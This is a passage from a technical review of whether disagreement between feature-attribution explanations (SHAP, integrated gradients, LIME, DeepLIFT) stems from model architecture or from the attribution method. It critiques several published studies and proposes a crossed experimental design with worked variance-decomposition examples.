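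It also takes a lot of computation. With 50 time steps, 50 features and a tenth of the steps above the threshold, it needs 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 sets of attributions to explain one series. A faster version masks each feature over the whole series and needs only 100. But it multiplies one score per feature by one score per time step, so it ranks the features in the same order at every step and can't show, for example, that temperature mattered early in a patient's record and blood pressure mattered later.

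### Trees and logistic regression on 24 tables

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that the model decides the explanation. The study trained three boosted-tree models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, with three random seeds each. It then compared the SHAP values of every pair of models on each test case where all five predicted the same label, about 68 percent of the test cases.

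The mean rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. The difference was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. Among the tree models, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.73 between boosted trees and about 0.6 between the random forest and the boosted trees. Thackshanaramana B concludes that equal predictions do not imply equal explanations, and attributes this to the hypothesis class, meaning the kind of function a model can represent.

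The copied columns show that the first half of that conclusion is right, but the second half is less secure. The five models agree only on the labels of the selected cases, not on their scores. The lenders with scores of 0.6a and 0.9b would pass this filter for the applicant at (1, 1), although they would disagree about anyone who scored high on only one feature. The logistic regressions also averaged 79 percent accuracy, compared with 82 to 83 percent for the trees. Much of the gap may therefore arise because the models learned different functions.

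The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples for the logistic regression, so every comparison between a tree and the linear model also changed the estimator. The study rules out sampling noise as the main cause of the differences between models, since the variance was 0.007 between KernelSHAP runs and 0.145 between models. But repeated runs can't reveal a difference in value function. If TreeSHAP ran in its path-dependent form, which uses no background rows, the two estimators would define an absent feature differently.

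A replication with LIME on five datasets suggests that this matters. The correlation between tree models hardly changed, at 0.658, but the correlation between trees and logistic regression rose to 0.580, so the gap fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana B attributes the fall to LIME's straight-line approximation, which makes all models look more alike. That may be correct, but a mismatch between SHAP estimators would produce the same pattern. LIME treats every model in the same way, so switching to it would remove the mismatch and raise only the correlation between tree and linear models. Running one marginal Shapley estimator on all five models with the same background rows would separate the two explanations.

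The study's central control compares XGBoost models that share a training set and differ only in their random seed. Their explanations correlated at exactly 1.000, with no variation, while those of XGBoost and logistic regression correlated at 0.369. Thackshanaramana B takes this as proof that training randomness explains none of the disagreement between models. However, XGBoost's default settings use every row and column for every tree, so the seed has nothing to randomize and the control may have compared identical models. In the main experiment, the explanations from different tree algorithms agreed far less than perfectly, even though the algorithms shared their test cases.

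A further experiment added neural networks. The last column gives the share of comparisons with a rank correlation below 0.5.

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

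Explanations from two neural networks agreed only slightly more than explanations from a neural network and a tree. Thackshanaramana B treats this as a limitation of the account and suggests that similar networks reach different solutions during training. Retraining the same neural network architecture may therefore change an explanation almost as much as switching to another kind of model.

In 76.8 percent of all comparisons, the two models had different sets of top three features. The figure was 87.6 percent when a tree model was compared with a linear one, which implies about 70 percent for pairs of tree models, so most of this disagreement doesn't depend on comparing different classes of model. For one criminal defendant, prior convictions rank first in the XGBoost explanation and age ranks first in the logistic regression explanation. The study reports a rank correlation of 0.30 between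 the two explanations, but the listed rankings give about 0.7 if the unlisted features come last. The top two features swap places, which matters to the defendant, but the lists as a whole are fairly similar.

### A theorem that proves too much

Thackshanaramana B also offers a theorem that if the true relationship in the data contains an interaction, two tree models should agree more closely than a tree and a linear model, and the gap should persist however much data there is. The intuition is sound, because one feature's SHAP value can depend on another feature's value in a tree but not in a linear model.

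One step in the proof contradicts the theorem. To show that two trees eventually agree, the proof relies on the premise that models with the same predictions have the same conditional expectations and therefore the same SHAP values. This premise doesn't require both models to be trees, so it also applies to a tree and a linear model with the same predictions. Under the theorem, however, their explanations must differ. The contradiction disappears if SHAP explains the scores and only the labels match, but then the theorem shows only that different scoring functions can have different attributions, which is unsurprising.

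A curved effect can create a gap even without interactions, which refutes the theorem's further claim that the gap then vanishes. Let the risk be 4(a − ½)² + 0.1b, with a and b independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. This risk has no interaction, but the best linear fit assigns zero weight to a because the risk rises equally toward both ends of its range. At (1, 1), a model that fits the curve gives a and b attributions of about (0.67, 0.05), while the linear model gives (0, 0.05), so the top feature changes from a to b.

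Correlation between columns also does not imply an interaction, although the study assumes it does when it says that almost every real table with correlated features meets its condition. In f = a + b, neither feature's effect depends on the other, even if a and b are closely correlated in the data.

### When the ranking of methods depends on the network

Several studies vary both the model and the method. Fan and colleagues compared explanations of three networks on three tasks from the MIMIC-IV hospital records: predicting death, diabetic ketoacidosis and length of stay. The networks were StageNet, which is a recurrent network for patient records, StageNet with an added attention layer, and a Transformer. Fan and colleagues scored each explanation method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

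IG beat KernelSHAP in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and beat LIME and random attributions in all nine. This is some evidence that differences between methods persist across models. It is not strong evidence for IG over KernelSHAP, since a fair coin would land heads at least seven times in nine tosses about 9 percent of the time. The score also depends on masking, and KernelSHAP's sampling error could account for some of its losses.

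DeepLIFT shows the opposite pattern. All three of its losses to random attributions involved attention, so its success seems to depend on the network's architecture. The Transformer's results on length of stay are less informative, because its accuracy was only 24 percent, versus 58 to 59 percent for the other two. Attention also allows explanations that weight attention maps by their gradients. This method beat IG in four of the six combinations with attention and was about 15 times faster.

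Changing the network can also change how much attribution methods agree. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) applied them to a bidirectional LSTM, which reads text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small pre-trained Transformer, using five language datasets, three training seeds per model and 500 test examples per dataset. Excluding pairs of methods that are close variants of each other, the average Kendall correlation among LIME, IG, DeepLIFT and the two gradient-based SHAP methods was 0.4281 on the LSTM and 0.1088 on DistilBERT.

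Some individual changes were much larger. On short film reviews, IG and DeepLIFT correlated at 0.868 on the LSTM, so they put about 93 percent of word pairs in the same order. On DistilBERT the correlation was 0.050, with about 52 percent of pairs in the same order, which is hardly better than chance. A figure for how much these two methods disagree is therefore meaningless without the name of the network.

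Part of the drop may be estimation error. IG and GradientShap are similar methods, yet on the same reviews they correlated at 0.971 on the LSTM but only 0.499 on DistilBERT. The low agreement on DistilBERT suggests that at least one estimate was noisy, or that small differences in baseline had a large effect. DistilBERT also differs from the LSTM in its pre-training and, on some datasets, in its accuracy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention.

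Neely and colleagues argue that agreement between methods shouldn't be used to measure quality, since different rankings may each capture part of what a model does. Their result therefore doesn't show that the methods explain the LSTM more faithfully.

Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, tested two networks and found that the best method changed from one to the other. The table gives the average fall in the predicted probability as the top-ranked words were removed.

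| Method | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.441 | 0.650 |
| LIME | 0.440 | 0.616 |
| SHAP, by masking words | 0.473 | 0.528 |

Siwek and colleagues warn against comparing the columns, because the test replaces words with the padding symbol and each network handles padding differently. The differences between columns therefore may not show that the network matters more than the method, strong as that evidence looks. The settings may also explain the reversal. SHAP used only 100 masked versions of articles up to 750 words long, and IG used 32 to 50 steps, which can be far too few for a recurrent network.

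### Training the same architecture again

Explanations can differ even between models with the same architecture. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) trained networks of the same design on chest X-rays, changing only details such as the random seed or the order of the training images. By their own measure, the explanations were only about 33 percent consistent on average. Consistency was 94 percent for kernel methods, an older kind of model that compares each new case with stored examples. Training a support vector machine, the best-known kernel method, leads to a single best solution, while training a neural network can lead to many different ones.

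The explanation method's random seed can matter much less than the model's training seed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained bidirectional LSTMs on students' behavior in online courses. It compared five training seeds with five seeds for a counterfactual method, which looks for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. Feature importance varied widely between the trained models but only slightly between runs of the method on one model. An analyst who reruns only the explanation method may therefore mistake a stable result for evidence about the task when it holds for just one trained network.

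If a study trains only one LSTM and one Transformer, differences between their explanations are hard to attribute to architecture. Retraining the LSTM could also change its explanations, and this variation could account for most of the difference between the two models.

Training also affects the quality of a network's explanations. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) kept several architectures unchanged but altered how they were trained. At each training step, they masked the features with the smallest gradients and penalized the network if its output changed. This raised the precision and recall of saliency on time series and reduced the vanishing saliency of recurrent networks, with little loss of accuracy. The results show that a network's poor explanations may come from ordinary training as much as from its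 architecture. On a small image dataset, however, each pass through the data took about three times as long. The technique also changes the network, so it can't explain one that is already in use.

### When everything changes at once

Applied studies often change the model and the estimator together. *ML-IAM v1.0* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained three models to imitate the large economic simulations behind climate scenarios. XGBoost, an LSTM and the attention-based Temporal Fusion Transformer all reached an R² of at least 0.97. The study then used SHAP to find which inputs drove the predictions, but the plots differed in both model and estimator.

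| | XGBoost | LSTM | Temporal Fusion Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | TreeExplainer | Expected gradients | Expected gradients |
| Past outputs among the inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Indicators for missing values | No | Yes | Yes |
| What one attribution covers | One time step | Three steps, summed | Fifteen steps, summed |

For carbon dioxide emissions, XGBoost's top feature was the previous value of the emissions, which the other two models never receive. It therefore disagrees with them about the top feature because of its inputs, not because it uses trees. For natural gas, nuclear power, methane and nitrous oxide, the leading outside driver was the carbon price, economic output or population, depending on the model. These results are not enough to determine whether the architecture, the estimator, the inputs or the number of steps caused this variation.

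Agreement between the models is more informative here than disagreement. Despite the differences, the carbon price was the leading outside driver of carbon dioxide, coal and oil in all three models. Shin and colleagues describe the patterns as suggestive and do not claim that their results isolate an effect of architecture.

### A crossed design

Measuring the two effects separately requires a crossed design, in which every method explains every trained model on the same cases. The table lists the sources of variation this design would separate.

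| Source of variation | What the study changes |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The kind of model, with the same training data and features |
| Training seed | Several trained copies of each architecture |
| Method | IG, baseline Shapley and others, with the same output and baseline |
| Architecture × method | Nothing extra; it is what remains after adding the two separate effects |
| Explanation seed | Repeated runs of each method on the same trained model |

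A small example compares two models, 0.8a + 0.2b and a²b, at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the attribution to a fully describes each explanation.

| Model | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8a + 0.2b | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| a²b | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

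The model accounts for 77 percent of the variance in the four attributions, the method for 11 percent, and the interaction between them for 11 percent. There is an interaction because the methods agree on the linear model but disagree on the model a²b.

However, these shares depend on which models and methods are compared, so we can't say whether the model or the method matters more without specifying both. If ab replaces the linear model, the attributions in its row become 0.5 and 0.5, and the model, the method and their combination each account for exactly a third. A fair study would choose models and methods that a practitioner would seriously consider.

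The same calculation can change how we interpret a published result. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) fine-tuned three image networks on chest X-rays. They used two gradient methods and measured how much the regions highlighted before fine-tuning overlapped with those highlighted after.

| Method | DenseNet201 | ResNet50V2 | InceptionV3 |
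|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.699 | 0.519 | 0.777 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.690 | 0.383 | 0.643 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under one method and DenseNet201 under the other, which supports their advice to name the method in any claim about stability. But the network accounts for 82 percent of the variance among these six averages, the method for 13 percent, and the interaction between them for only 5 percent. ResNet50V2 is clearly the least stable under both methods. The method's small share is expected because the two methods are closely related. Each network was trained only once, so the 82 percent also includes random variation between training runs.

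Repeated training is therefore essential. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses separate seeds for the model and the explanation, so that differences between trained models aren't confused with sampling noise. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) makes a similar separation for the language models BERT and ModernBERT. It measures how much methods differ in the words and positions they favor, and how much those preferences change between training seeds. Methods still differed on the same trained model, so the model can't be the only source of the preferences.

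A study has to use the content of the explanations as its outcome. For methods that satisfy completeness, it can compare the attributions directly, as in the small example, and sum the variance over all features. Methods that measure slopes need a separate analysis or a comparison of ranks, because their values aren't shares of the same total.

Two more models would help show how architecture affects attributions. One is a network trained to copy a tree ensemble's scores instead of the original labels. If its scores match the trees' on real data but its attributions still differ, the cause must be either how the models behave away from that data or the estimator. The other is a rewired copy of a network that computes the same function. Exact IG and Shapley values are the same for the original and the copy, so any difference in the computed values is numerical error. A difference in DeepLIFT's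 attributions measures how much they depend on the wiring.

Ordinary gradient methods don't work on trees, so some cells of the design will stay empty. Researchers can compare trees with networks using one Shapley estimator, and they can compare perturbation-based with gradient-based methods on the networks alone, but they can't estimate the full interaction between model type and attribution method.

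The results also need error bars based on the number of independent observations. The comparison of trees and logistic regression has 93,510 pairs of explanations, but they come from about 9,351 cases in 24 datasets, and cases from the same dataset tend to behave alike. Resampling whole datasets would give intervals that account for this. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies scores for automatically written explanations of language models' internal features, reports its results in a suitable form, as shares of variance with intervals. For one score on the small model Pythia-160M, the choice of text corpus accounted for 38 percent of the variance (95 percent interval 29 to 48) and architecture for 2 percent (1 to 5).
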